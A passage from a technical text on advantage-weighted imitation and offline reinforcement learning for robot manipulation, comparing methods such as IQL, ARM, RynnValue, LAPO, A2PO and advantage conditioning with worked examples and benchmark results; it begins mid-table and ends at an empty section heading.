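| Monte Carlo | 0.25 or 1.00, by operator | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Bootstrapping from the average | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Best recorded action | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Kostrikov and colleagues reported their clearest gains on simulated mazes where a four-legged robot must join pieces of different routes. Their method made a small change to earlier ones by using a different loss for V.

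An intermediate expectile describes an imaginary operator rather than any real contributor. In the earlier example with the crooked nut, twelve operators pushed (Q = 0.25) and eight straightened first (Q = 0.75). The 0.9 expectile weights the better action nine times as heavily, so it equals 0.68, the value of an operator who straightens the nut 86% of the time instead of the 40% in the data. Straightening now has an advantage of only +0.07, and pushing has −0.43. As with the rising baseline in CRR, the ratio between their exponential weights stays the same, but a filter on advantage can become stricter.

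The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets τ to 0.7, which would give 0.55 for the crooked nut. A much higher τ can hurt, because V then depends more on whichever Q-value the network has overestimated most. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a high τ lowered IQL's total score by 16.2%.

### Separating skill from luck

Whether 0.9 is a sensible value for outcomes of 0 and 1 depends on why the outcomes differ. If half the operators took an action that always works and half took one that always fails, a policy that picks the first action can succeed nearly every time. If everyone took the same action and it worked half the time, no choice can raise the success rate above 0.5, and 0.9 is far too optimistic.

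IQL treats these cases differently because it uses a different loss for each source of variation. It fits Q with squared error, which averages the outcomes of each action, so luck cancels out. It then fits V with an expectile loss on those Q-values, so the expectile is affected only by differences between actions. If everyone took the same action, its Q-value and V are both 0.5. Applying the 0.9 expectile directly to the twenty outcomes of the crooked nut, nine of them successes, would give 0.88, even though always straightening the nut succeeds only 75% of the time.

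How well Q separates an action's value from luck depends on the Q-network. Robot actions are continuous, so almost every action occurs only once in the dataset, and the network has to average the outcomes of similar actions. If it overfits and memorises individual outcomes instead, its Q-values will include luck.

Many robotics methods don't estimate Q and instead use V(s′) − V(s), the change in value between two recorded moments, as the advantage. With a success label and no discount, the true advantage before the final reward is the average of V(s′) over all the states that could follow the action, minus V(s). These methods replace that average with V(s′) for the one state that was recorded. For the crooked nut, let V(s′) be 1 if it seats and 0 if it jams. The difference is then +0.55 for every action that worked and −0.45 for every action that didn't. The average over all twelve pushes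 is −0.20, which is the correct advantage for pushing.

Exponentiating the differences creates the bias, because high values gain more weight than low values lose. At β = 0.2, correct advantages give a policy that pushes 11% of the time. Using V(s′) − V(s) instead gives the few lucky pushes so much weight that the policy pushes 34% of the time. Lowering β doesn't remove the problem, because it selects lucky outcomes more strictly.

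Fitting V directly to an upper expectile of r + γV(s′), without a Q-network to average over luck first, adds another bias. Lucky transitions raise V, and bootstrapping spreads the overestimate to earlier states. Neither bias arises in a deterministic setting, where an action always has the same result. Zhou and colleagues use a difference of this kind to weight waypoints that come later in the same recording. The further apart the two moments are, the more luck and later behaviour the difference includes.

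### Estimating progress from pairs of frames

Subtracting two values also combines their errors. If two predictions of progress are each off by 0.05, independently, their difference is typically off by 0.07, but two seconds of a three-minute task change true progress by only about 0.01. Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) therefore train one network to predict progress from a pair of images in *χ0*, a system for handling clothes with two-armed robots. There is less reason to do this if errors on neighbouring frames are similar, because they then partly cancel in the subtraction.

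Yu and colleagues' estimator, Stage Advantage, is a vision-language model that receives images from two moments in one episode. It is trained to predict the difference between their timestamps, which varies at random. Similar-looking images can occur at different stages of a long task, so the model also receives a stage number from human annotators. Folding a T-shirt has two stages (flattening and folding), hanging a shirt has three, and sorting clothes has four. After training, Yu and colleagues rank the samples by predicted progress and label the top 30% positive and the rest negative.

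Timestamp labels treat two seconds of fumbling the same as two seconds of clean folding in the same episode. The network can still learn to tell them apart, presumably because nearly identical images are close together in time in most episodes. It would then predict little progress for a fumble that leaves the shirt where it was. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels assume the task always moves forward, which isn't true when an operator drops something and starts again. The estimator also scores an action by what happened afterward, so a lucky result still raises the action's score.

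The baseline, modeled on the advantage-conditioning method RECAP, computes advantages by subtracting value estimates 50 steps apart. Stage Advantage gave a smoother signal than this baseline and better policies on folding and sorting. The policy results matter more than the smoothness, since even a constant signal would be perfectly smooth. Each success rate comes from ten trials for each of three garment types. The headline gain of nearly 250% over π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, is for the whole system, which also merges several trained policies and adds recordings of recoveries.

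Yu and colleagues found that, under identical settings, data quality alone moved success rates between 20% and 60%, and some algorithmic gains on poor demonstrations shrank or disappeared on good ones. We should expect this pattern from a method that weights actions by quality, since it has less to correct in good data.

*ARM* (Advantage Reward Modeling; Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses backward steps directly. Annotators compare two moments and label the change +1 if the task moved forward, −1 if it moved backward and 0 if little changed. A network trained on these labels takes in five frames at a time, along with the robot's joint readings and the instruction, and classifies the change between each frame and the next. A separate output detects completion. Setting progress to 1 at completion and adding up the predicted changes gives a progress curve P_t that can fall as well as rise.

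The advantage of a sequence of H actions is then:

$$\Delta G_t = (P_{t+H} - P_t)\,\frac{L}{\bar{L}}$$

Here L is the episode's length and L̄ is the average length in the dataset. In a complete episode, progress rises by about H/L per sequence on average, so multiplying by the factor L/L̄ gives H/L̄ in every episode. An operator who is steadily slow therefore gets about the same weights as one who is steadily fast. ARM mainly picks out the better parts within each recording and does little to favour the better operator.

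The weights increase linearly with the gain rather than exponentially, from 0 for a sequence two standard deviations below the average, to 0.5 at the average, to 1 at two standard deviations above. A sequence one standard deviation below average therefore still gets a weight of 0.25, although Mao and colleagues describe this weighting as filtering out backward movements.

The test task for ARM was to take a towel from a pile, fold it and place it in a box within 120 seconds. The dataset held 809 expert demonstrations and 163 corrections of a policy's errors. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 62.1% of trials. Weighting with SARM, an earlier progress model that needs annotators to mark every subtask, reached 78.5%. Replacing SARM with the ARM network raised this to 92.3%, and the new weights raised it to 99.4%. Completed towels per hour rose from 18 with cloning to 32. Annotators labelled 250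 samples in an eight-hour shift instead of 100. These gains are large, but they come from one task and mostly expert data.

### Predicting the time to completion

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces normalised progress with the number of seconds left until the task is complete. The team, at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, trained the model on more than 7,000 hours of robot recordings, simulations and first-person video of people. The labels again come from timestamps, after the team trimmed movements that followed completion.

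Estimated seconds remaining fit the definition of value better than percentage complete does. If the estimate is correct for the behaviour policy, it falls by one second on average for each second that policy runs. The drop in the estimate minus the time elapsed is therefore an advantage with the right baseline already included. Percentage complete has no such fixed rate, because a second is a larger share of a short recording than of a long one.

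A network can predict these labels without understanding the images. If it always receives eight evenly spaced frames in order, it can guess the time remaining from a frame's position. Huang and colleagues therefore sample frames at irregular times, shuffle many of the sequences, and prevent predictions for one frame from using those for another. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model ranks failed, poor and successful attempts. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The full model, RynnValue, scored 0.704 on robots and tasks outside its training data. It scored 0.159 without shuffling and 0.207 with evenly spaced frames. An earlier model, Robometer, scored 0.292 when trained on progress alone and 0.655 when it also learned from preference labels. The choice of target alone can't explain the improvement, since RynnValue without shuffling did worse than the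 progress-only Robometer.

To train policies, the team kept a reward of −1 per step and 0 on successful completion, and added a shaping term. Let Φ(s) be minus the predicted time remaining. The shaped reward is:

$$r' = r + \kappa\,(\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s))$$

The constant κ sets the strength of the extra term. When these terms are added up over an episode with discounting, each Φ cancels against the next, leaving only the first and the last. If Φ is zero at the end, shaping lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same κΦ(s), and every advantage stays the same. (In failed episodes Φ isn't zero at the end, so the cancellation there is incomplete.)

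With perfect value estimates, shaping would therefore make almost no difference, but in practice it made a large one. Huang and colleagues collected about 100 successful attempts on each of four real tasks, kept every failure along the way, and trained π0.5 with IQL. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 trials per task.

| Training | Bread in basket | Steak with spatula | Box in drawer | Two-armed box transfer | Average |
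|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 23.8 |
| IQL, unshaped reward | 70 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 |
| IQL, Robometer shaping | 80 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 63.8 |
| IQL, RynnValue shaping | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 82.5 |

IQL with the unshaped reward did no better than imitation, probably because information about success had to propagate back from the end of each episode through many bootstrapped estimates, while shaping supplies some of it at every step. If so, the main obstacle on these tasks is inaccurate value estimates, more than the definition of success. The lead over Robometer is clear on the drawer task but is only one trial on the box transfer.

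Using the same model as a filter worked less well. Huang and colleagues pooled the demonstrations from all four tasks and removed segments that RynnValue scored as poor. Average success with cloning rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, but on the drawer task it fell from 40% to 0%. They suspect the filter removed useful segments because the outside cameras don't show how securely the gripper holds the box. IQL with shaping reached 90% on that task, helped by human success labels that can correct a misleading potential. Cloning can't learn from segments the filter wrongly removed, though the training set-ups also differ in other ways.

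The time target also assumes that faster is better. Huang and colleagues name energy, safety and precision as costs that it leaves out.

### Separate estimates of success and speed

An action can raise the chance of success but take more time, and a single value estimate can't represent the two effects separately. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, train two estimates using only a success or failure label for each episode. The first, p(s), is the probability that the current policy will succeed from s, and is trained on both successes and failures. The second, V_e(s), is minus the number of steps to success, and is trained only on successes. V_e alone would favour a fast, risky movement, because its training data excludes the attempts in which that risk led to failure.

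Each estimate gives its own advantage. The one for success is the change in z(s), the log-odds of p(s), and the one for speed is the step-count advantage:

$$A_v = z(s') - z(s), \qquad A_e = -1 + V_e(s') - V_e(s)$$

The weight combines them according to how likely success already is:

$$g = 1 + \tanh\big((1 - p(s))\,A_v + p(s)\,A_e\big)$$

If a good grasp raises the probability of success from 20% to 50% and progress in time is exactly as expected, the weight is 1.80. If success is already 95% likely and the robot spends a step regrasping without getting closer to the goal, the weight is 0.26. Weights lie between 0 and 2, so no single error can dominate a batch as it can with an uncapped exponential.

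Fang and colleagues' method is for a robot that keeps practising while a person sometimes takes over. If an episode succeeds after a takeover, crediting the whole episode would reward the mistake that made the takeover necessary. They therefore apply the outcome only to what the policy did after the last takeover. The same problem affects any fixed dataset that mixes policy attempts with human corrections.

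The experiments covered three two-armed tasks with soft objects, with 200 initial demonstrations per task and 50 test trials per policy. Supervised fine-tuning succeeded in 36% of trials at zipping a pencil pouch, 44% at filling a paper bag and 12% at packing snacks. After the first phase of practice, hierarchical weighting reached 60%, 78% and 22%, the best results among four methods with the same practice budget. Further rounds, which also weighted the human corrections, raised the best policies to 92%, 88% and 38%. The first-phase results are the fairer comparison because the final policies also had more practice.

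Adding the speed estimate shortened successful attempts on all three tasks, by 55, 162 and 32 frames on average. Fang and colleagues also compared their method with a filter based on a single value estimate, which kept only 19% to 27% of the robot's own actions. Even the version with only the success estimate beat the filter on every task. However, that version also assigned credit differently around takeovers, so the gain may not come from softer weights alone. Failed attempts get a weight of zero whatever their estimates, so a good grasp early in a failed episode never trains the policy.

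## When demonstrations conflict or good ones are rare

Even with correct advantages, weighted imitation can produce a bad policy. Two good actions may conflict in a way the policy network can't represent, or good actions may be so rare that no reasonable weight can compensate.

### Policies that land between two good actions

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and steering is a single number, −1 for left and +1 for right. Half the operators steer left and half steer right, and both ways work equally well. Every advantage is zero, so every weight is 1 at any temperature. A Gaussian policy, which predicts a mean and a spread, fits these recordings best with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its mean action drives straight at the obstacle. If the obstacle blocks every action between −0.5 and 0.5, 38% of actions sampled from the policy also hit it.

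Maximum likelihood causes this because it penalises a policy heavily for giving a recorded action low probability, and much less for placing probability in the empty middle. The Gaussian therefore stretches to cover both sides. Minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction would let the policy settle on one side, but that requires the behaviour policy's probability for each action, which nobody knows for a group of human operators.

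Weighting can help if one side is better. In *LAPO*, Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues built a toy task of this kind, where the reward is 10 for going right, 1 for going left, and 0 for anything else. Most recordings go left. The Gaussian's mean reaches the right-hand lane only when right turns carry at least 75% of the total weight. If 10% of the recordings go right, each right turn must therefore count at least 27 times as much as a left turn. The two advantages differ by 9, so β must be below about 2.7.

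In the toy task, AWAC earned an average of 2.43 with a Gaussian policy and 4.39 with a mixture of Gaussians, because the mixture could represent both lanes. If the mixture policy never hit the obstacle, an average of 4.39 means it went right only 38% of the time.

LAPO (latent-variable advantage-weighted policy optimisation), a 2022 method, deals with both problems. It trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each recorded action into a short code z and a decoder turns z and the situation s back into an action. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution p(z), so codes near zero decode into actions like the recorded ones. The advantage weight multiplies the whole loss:

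$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|s,a)}[\log p(a|s,z)] - c\,D_{KL}(q(z|s,a)\,\|\,p(z))\Big)\right]$$

Here q is the encoder, p(a|s,z) is the decoder, and c balances the two terms. A separate policy then learns to choose the z whose decoded action has the highest Q-value. Its choices are limited to a fixed range because extreme values of z can decode into actions that nobody took.

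With random codes z, LAPO's decoder scored 4.24 on the toy task, no better than the mixture. Using a policy to choose z raised the score to 10.00, the maximum. PLAS, an earlier method, also has a policy over z but doesn't weight the decoder's training, and it scored 1.00. Its decoder had learned the common left turn and could produce almost nothing else. Weighting therefore allowed LAPO's decoder to produce the rare action, and maximising Q led the policy to select it.

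Chen and colleagues also tested twelve simulated walking, maze and kitchen tasks, with data from different tasks or from different ways of doing one task. LAPO scored highest on nine. Replacing AWAC's Gaussian policy with a mixture raised its score on five tasks and lowered it on six, but in robomimic a mixture clearly helped on data from several people. So a more flexible policy helps on some datasets but doesn't reliably solve the problem alone.

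### Keeping the poor actions but labelling them

Heavy weighting makes the effective dataset smaller, and Qing, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A2PO* that it discards too much data. In their toy task, an agent makes one jump and is rewarded for landing on either of two goals, but most recorded jumps fail. LAPO did poorly on this task, and its decoder favoured neither of the successful jumps.

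A2PO (advantage-aware policy optimisation) trains its autoencoder on all the data and gives it the advantage as an extra input, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1:

$$\xi = \tanh\big(\min(Q_1(s,a), Q_2(s,a)) - V(s)\big)$$

Q₁ and Q₂ are trained separately, and using the lower estimate guards against overestimation. The policy also receives ξ as an input. One part of its loss raises the Q-value of the action it chooses when ξ = 1, and the other trains it to imitate each recorded action when given that action's own ξ. A failed jump therefore trains the policy's behavior at a low ξ and has little influence at ξ = 1, the setting the agent uses at run time. Because tanh levels off quickly, advantages of 3 and 10 produce nearly identical values, so the method depends on the scale of the rewards.

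On a one-legged hopping task with equal parts random and mediocre data, A2PO scored 62.1, compared with 22.6 for the next best advantage-weighted method and 4.2 for LAPO. When Qing and colleagues fixed the advantage input ξ at 1 for every action during training, performance fell substantially, especially on mixed data. This suggests that the advantage input matters, not just the larger model around it.

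The A2PO paper reports a lead of more than 21% over the next best weighted method, but the totals in its locomotion table differ by about 14%. It also lists LAPO at 0.0 on a small ant maze where Chen and colleagues had reported 91.3. Using the scores that each team reported for its own method, LAPO beats A2PO on five of the six mazes. Differences in code or dataset versions may explain some of these discrepancies, but the maze results don't establish which method is better.

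### Weighting whole episodes

The weighted policy is the behaviour policy multiplied by exp(A/β), so a good action that is rare in the demonstrations needs a large weight to become likely. If only 1% of the recordings in some situation contain the good action and the usual action has a weight of about 1, the good action needs a weight of 99 to reach a probability of 50%. With AWR's cap of 20, it reaches 17%.

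Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, change the behaviour policy instead. They draw some episodes more often than others during training, which has the same effect as using data from a better group of demonstrators. Any offline method can then train on the resampled data. They choose the episode weights that maximise the average advantage plus β times the entropy of the weights, which prevents one episode from taking everything. The solution is again exponential:

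$$w_i = \frac{\exp(A_i/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(A_j/\beta)}, \qquad A_i = G_i - \hat{V}(s_{i,0})$$

G_i is the return of episode i, and V̂(s_{i,0}) is the return a regression predicts from the episode's starting situation. Every time step in the episode gets the same weight.

Subtracting V̂ corrects for how easy the start was. Suppose episodes return 0.9 on average when the nut starts beside the rod and 0.3 when it starts across the table. An operator who scores 0.8 from the easy start has done slightly worse than average, while one who scores 0.6 from the hard start has done much better. At β = 0.1, weighting by return would make the easy episode count about 7 times as much as the hard one, while weighting by episodic advantage makes the hard episode count about 55 times as much as the easy one.

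The correction adjusts only for how an episode starts. If the nut slips by chance halfway through, the whole episode loses weight, while a fumble in an otherwise excellent episode gains weight along with the rest. The theory therefore assumes that actions have predictable results. Hong and colleagues also tested their weighting on simple control tasks with random outcomes, where it still beat uniform sampling.

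In their main tests, they used four simulated locomotion tasks and datasets in which 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the data was expert or mediocre and the rest was random. Episode weighting beat uniform sampling at every proportion, for plain cloning as well as for CQL, IQL and TD3+BC (a method that maximises Q while imitating the data). With 5% to 10% good data, it matched the scores those methods had reached on expert data alone. On 30 ordinary benchmark datasets, where good episodes are less rare, it made little difference to CQL, IQL and TD3+BC. It substantially improved plain cloning there, but the other three still did better with the same weighting. The correction for starting situations had no visible effect in the locomotion tests either, probably because all the episodes start in nearly the same way.

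Keeping only the best 10% of episodes consistently did worse than weighting. When only 1% of the data was good, it also did worse than using all the episodes, because nine out of ten of the episodes it kept were still poor. A cutoff works only if someone knows roughly how many episodes are good.

Hong and colleagues found a rough way to predict before training how much episode weighting will help. They average the squared amount by which returns exceed the mean, with returns below the mean contributing zero. Among datasets with similar average returns, episode weighting helped more when this number was high, because some demonstrators had done far better than average.

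### Finding good actions in noisy data

Weighting whole episodes helps little when no episode is good throughout. In *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, Grigsby and Qi (2021) tested advantage filtering on datasets that ranged from nearly all expert data to nearly all noise. The noisiest dataset with any expert data had 100,000 time steps from experts and 6.5 million from poor policies. Another dataset contained only data from poor policies, whose average returns were below 400 out of 1,000.

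With exponential weights, a setting's rank on one task poorly predicted its rank on another, which made a good default hard to choose in advance, so a binary filter was used instead. The filter often rejected more than half the data and sometimes 90%. In a batch of 512 examples, a 90% rejection rate leaves about 51 to train the policy, which makes each update much noisier.

The remedy changes how training batches are drawn. The value network still trains on uniformly drawn data, so it can re-evaluate every action. The policy trains on batches that favor actions whose last estimated advantage was high, and the filter then checks those actions again. The table gives average returns out of 1,000.

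| Task and data | Cloning | Filter | Filter with prioritised sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, great and expert | 795 | 834 | 859 |
| Two-legged walker, 65 to 1 | 69 | 502 | 828 |
| Two-legged walker, poor only | 44 | 467 | 538 |
| Four-legged walker, great and expert | 689 | 729 | 658 |
| Four-legged walker, 65 to 1 | 99 | 540 | 728 |
| Four-legged walker, poor only | 101 | 393 | 746 |
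| Reaching arm, great and expert | 134 | 451 | 137 |
| Reaching arm, 65 to 1 | 17 | 947 | 961 |
| Reaching arm, poor only | 26 | 936 | 945 |

Cloning fails when the data is mostly noise, while the filter combines good moments from policies that were poor overall. On the best data, the walking scores mostly differ by no more than the variation between training runs. Prioritised sampling can also overfit this data because it repeats a small set of actions.

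Surprisingly, the filter did far better on the reaching task with noisy data than with expert data. This may be because expert recordings cover too few situations for the policy to recover from its own mistakes. This is only a plausible explanation, because the expert-data score of 451 varied widely between runs.

### When adding data makes a policy worse

Like noise, data collected for other tasks can keep an algorithm from learning from useful data. Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand using recordings from agents that had learned to stand, walk or run. They recomputed the rewards so that all three datasets rewarded standing. AWAC learned to stand from any one of the datasets but scored close to zero when trained on all three combined.

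When Cetin and colleagues added data from other tasks to data collected for the target task, AWAC's total score across four simulated bodies fell from 355.5 to 276.4, out of roughly 400. IQL and TD3+BC also got worse. TD3, which has no imitation term, improved, but its total was still the lowest.

They tested four explanations, each with its own remedy:

- **The policy stays too close to the data.** At run time, they sampled 50 actions from the policy and took the one with the highest Q-value. This helped a four-legged robot but hurt the humanoid.
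- **The networks are too small.** They replaced policy networks with two layers of 256 units by networks with five layers of 1,024, and added one layer to the value networks.
- **The Q-values are too uncertain.** They trained five value networks instead of two, which gave a small but consistent improvement.
- **The weights make training noisy.** They drew actions in proportion to exp(A/β) and gave each an equal weight in the loss, instead of drawing uniformly and weighting the loss.

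Larger networks helped by far the most, raising AWAC's total on the combined data from 276.4 to 355.9 with no other change. This was almost exactly what the small networks had scored on the target-task data. The resampling version, ASAC, did no better than AWAC, so noise from weighting the loss was not the main obstacle. The full study took more than 50,000 training runs.

This complicates the argument for flexible policies. Cetin and colleagues did find that AWAC's Gaussian policy was often far from the best actions on combined data. But policies with more expressive distributions collapsed in training, while large Gaussian policies worked. A likely reason is that a running humanoid and a standing one are usually in different situations, and a larger network can distinguish them. But a larger network can't help a Gaussian policy when two operators take opposite actions in exactly the same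 situation.

Cetin and colleagues also argue that larger networks make episode weighting unnecessary. Results on six locomotion datasets with 90% random data support this for IQL but clearly contradict it for TD3+BC. A large IQL network with uniform sampling scored 500.5 in total, compared with 478.1 for ordinary IQL with the weighted sampling of Hong and colleagues. For TD3+BC, the large network scored only 326.5, compared with 474.6 for weighted sampling.

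### Weighted imitation against policy gradients

A weighted policy might also fall short because weighted imitation makes poor use of the value network. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this by training a value network first and then applying different methods of policy extraction, the step that turns value estimates into a policy. They compared three methods in eight simulated environments:

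- **AWR** imitates recorded actions with exponential advantage weights.
- **DDPG+BC** (deep deterministic policy gradient with behaviour cloning) adjusts the policy's action in the direction that raises Q, while a cloning term keeps it near the data.
- **SfBC** clones the data, samples several actions from the clone and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

The DDPG+BC objective is:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s, \bar{a}_\pi(s)) + \lambda \log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

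Here ā_π(s) is the policy's mean action and λ sets the strength of the cloning term. Park and colleagues learned values with IQL, SARSA (which estimates the value of the behaviour policy), and a contrastive method for goal-conditioned tasks. They varied the amount of data for the value network and the policy separately, and tuned each extraction method for each setting. They completed 15,488 training runs in total.

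DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and value method. The table shows a selection of average scores.

| Environment (value method) | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data (IQL) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data (SARSA) | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Ant maze with goals (contrastive) | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Ant maze, single task (IQL) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
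| Kitchen (IQL) | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Manipulation from images (IQL) | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Manipulation from images (contrastive) | 13 | 16 | 15 |

Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weaker results, one of which is that its actions stay within the range of the recorded ones, while a policy gradient can move a little beyond them towards higher Q-values. This explains why AWR falls furthest behind on exploratory data, where few recorded actions are good.

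Sharp weights also shrink the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information. A common formula is (Σw)²/Σw². If 1,000 examples each have a weight of e² and one more has a weight of e¹⁰, the effective sample size is only 1.8. On a dataset of 100,000 time steps, AWR at a low temperature fitted the training data increasingly well while getting worse on held-out data.

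The remaining problem arises when every recorded situation is unique. In the earlier three-action example, the probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one action's probability means lowering another's. When each situation has only one recorded action, a sufficiently flexible network can raise the probability of every recorded action at once, good or bad, and so approach plain cloning despite the weights.

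For robot manipulation, Park and colleagues go too far in concluding that practitioners should always prefer the policy gradient. The differences there were small, and AWR did better in one of the two comparisons on images. A policy gradient also relies on Q-values for actions that are not in the data, and for diffusion policies it has to pass through every refinement step. Weighting can work very well on a real robot, as in the ARM towel-folding experiment, where weighted imitation far outperformed cloning.

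More recent work supports part of the diagnosis but keeps weighted imitation. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, search near each recorded action for one with a higher Q-value, then train the policy by weighted regression on the improved actions. The search radius is larger around actions with low advantage, where there is more to gain, and smaller around good ones. The policy can therefore move a limited distance from the recorded actions. They report state-of-the-art scores on standard locomotion and maze benchmarks.

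Mao and colleagues also prove that a policy can't do much better than the behaviour policy μ if it must stay close to it. If the KL divergence is at most 2ε and no reward exceeds R_max, the expected returns J satisfy:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\mu) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

This supports the worry about mostly poor data, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, while the last term is 20,000√ε. The bound rules nothing out unless the divergence is below about 0.00005.

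### When weighting should beat cloning

When the advantages are exact and the temperature β is fairly high, the gain from weighting in a given situation is approximately the variance of the advantages divided by β. In the three-action example, the variance is 8.7, so the estimated gain at β = 10 is 0.87, close to the actual 0.79. Weighting therefore helps most where people made different choices and those choices affected the outcome. If everyone grasped the nut equally well, the variance is near zero and weighting gains almost nothing.

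Keeping the best episodes and cloning them works when good operators perform well throughout and luck has little effect. As tasks get longer, this approach discards more good actions. Suppose a task needs ten separate decisions and operators get each one right 80% of the time, independently. About 11% of episodes contain no mistake. At 50% per decision, only about one episode in a thousand is free of mistakes, yet half the recorded actions at every step are right. A method that weights individual actions can use all of these right actions, provided that its value estimates are accurate enough to distinguish them from the wrong ones.

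Discarding episodes also removes situations that the robot may need to recognise. Park and colleagues let offline policies continue training through practice and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, this error barely changed in the recorded situations, but it fell in the situations the policies reached themselves, and they failed less often. In a separate test, the team added noise to expert policies during data collection. The data got worse but covered more situations, and the policies trained on it generally improved. In both cases, covering the right situations mattered more than having only excellent actions.

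Soft weights keep more of the demonstrations' coverage than a filter does. In the RynnValue experiments, removing segments with poor scores ruined the cloned policy on the drawer task, though the scores may have been wrong. Plain cloning keeps all the coverage but learns the mistakes too, which is a reasonable trade when the mistakes are mild and the policy has enough capacity.

Cloning also needs no reward, value network or temperature, each of which can introduce errors. Park and colleagues note that in practice, collecting more expert data and tuning imitation learning often beats offline reinforcement learning. In Guo and colleagues' Square experiments, enough extra demonstrations from the inexperienced pair of operators made up for their lower quality. Recording those extra demonstrations may take less work than building a value estimate good enough to weight the existing ones.

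## Conditioning on the advantage instead of weighting by it

A weighted policy learns very little from poor actions, and a filtered one learns nothing from them. But a recording of a fumble also shows how the nut looks from the wrist camera and how the arm responds to commands. Advantage conditioning keeps that information by training the policy on every recorded action with ordinary imitation. The policy receives a label for high or low advantage as an extra input, and the programmer sets it to high at run time. Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine tried this in 2019, and A2PO is a later variant.

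Large robot policies provide a second motive for conditioning. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve a vision-language-action model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model generates actions by flow matching, which makes policy gradients hard to apply. AWR avoids that problem, but they regard it as a kind of filtered imitation that wastes much of the data. Conditioning keeps the training loss unchanged and only adds an input.

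### Why the "positive" label gives a better policy

Label a recorded action + if its advantage exceeds a threshold and − otherwise. A policy that imitates perfectly with this label as an input learns μ(a|s,+), the proportions in which people took each action among the positive examples. By Bayes' rule:

$$\mu(a|s,+) = \mu(a|s)\,\frac{p(+|s,a)}{p(+|s)}$$

The denominator is the share of examples in situation s that are positive, which is the same for every action. Conditioning therefore multiplies the behaviour policy's probability of each action by that action's chance of a positive label, whereas weighting multiplies it by exp(A/β).

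Its average advantage in situation s is:

$$\sum_a \mu(a|s,+)\,A(s,a) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\big(A(s,a),\,p(+|s,a)\big)}{p(+|s)}$$

This uses the fact that advantages average zero under μ. If actions with higher advantages are at least as likely to get the positive label, the covariance can't be negative, so the conditioned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy in every situation. Like MARWIL's guarantee, this one assumes exact advantages and a network that fits perfectly.

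With a threshold of zero, the actions in the three-action example get shares of 50%, 50% and 0%, as they did under advantage filtering. An ideal policy conditioned on a yes-or-no label is the same as an ideal filtered policy, so any benefit of conditioning over filtering must come from what a real network learns from the negative examples, such as better visual features.

The derivation also requires some positive examples in each situation. If no recorded action exceeds the threshold, p(+|s) is zero and the network has to extrapolate from positive actions in other situations. A stricter threshold makes this more common.

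### Guidance above 1

In practice, the same action can get different labels in different recordings, because the estimated advantage depends partly on what happened next. Suppose every action on the crooked nut gets a positive label if the nut then seats. Pushing is then positive in 3 of 12 recordings and straightening in 6 of 8. The conditioned policy pushes a third of the time and succeeds in 58% of attempts, as does a policy cloned from the successes alone.

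Guidance sharpens the policy by raising the effect of the label to a power w:

$$\pi_w(a|s) \propto \mu(a|s)\left(\frac{\mu(a|s,+)}{\mu(a|s)}\right)^w \propto \mu(a|s)\,p(+|s,a)^w$$

At w = 0 this is plain cloning, and at w = 1 it is the conditioned policy. At w = 2 the policy pushes 14% of the time and succeeds in 68% of attempts. At w = 3 it pushes 5% of the time and succeeds in 72%, close to the 75% it would reach by always straightening. If each action in a given state always got the same label, p(+|s,a) would be 0 or 1, and raising it to a higher power would change nothing. So in theory, guidance above 1 helps only where labels are uncertain.

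A flow-matching policy can do this without a second network. During training, the program sometimes omits the label, so the network learns to predict a direction both with and without it. At each refinement step, the robot combines the two predictions:

$$v = v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,s) + w\,\big[v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,s,+) - v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,s)\big]$$

This is classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. When w is above 1, it moves the action further in the direction associated with the positive label than the conditioned policy would. It matches the formula for π_w exactly only for finished actions, so applying it to partly refined ones is an approximation.

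Amin and colleagues found that high values of w can push actions to the edge of the range the policy has learned, which makes the robot move too aggressively. They use values of 1.5 to 2.5 where guidance is useful, but mostly make the policy more selective by raising the threshold. CFGRL, an earlier 2025 method by Kevin Frans and colleagues, instead fixes the threshold at zero and tunes w at run time. (The π*0.6 paper calls this strength β, so a larger β there makes the policy sharper, the opposite of the temperature.)

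### How RECAP works

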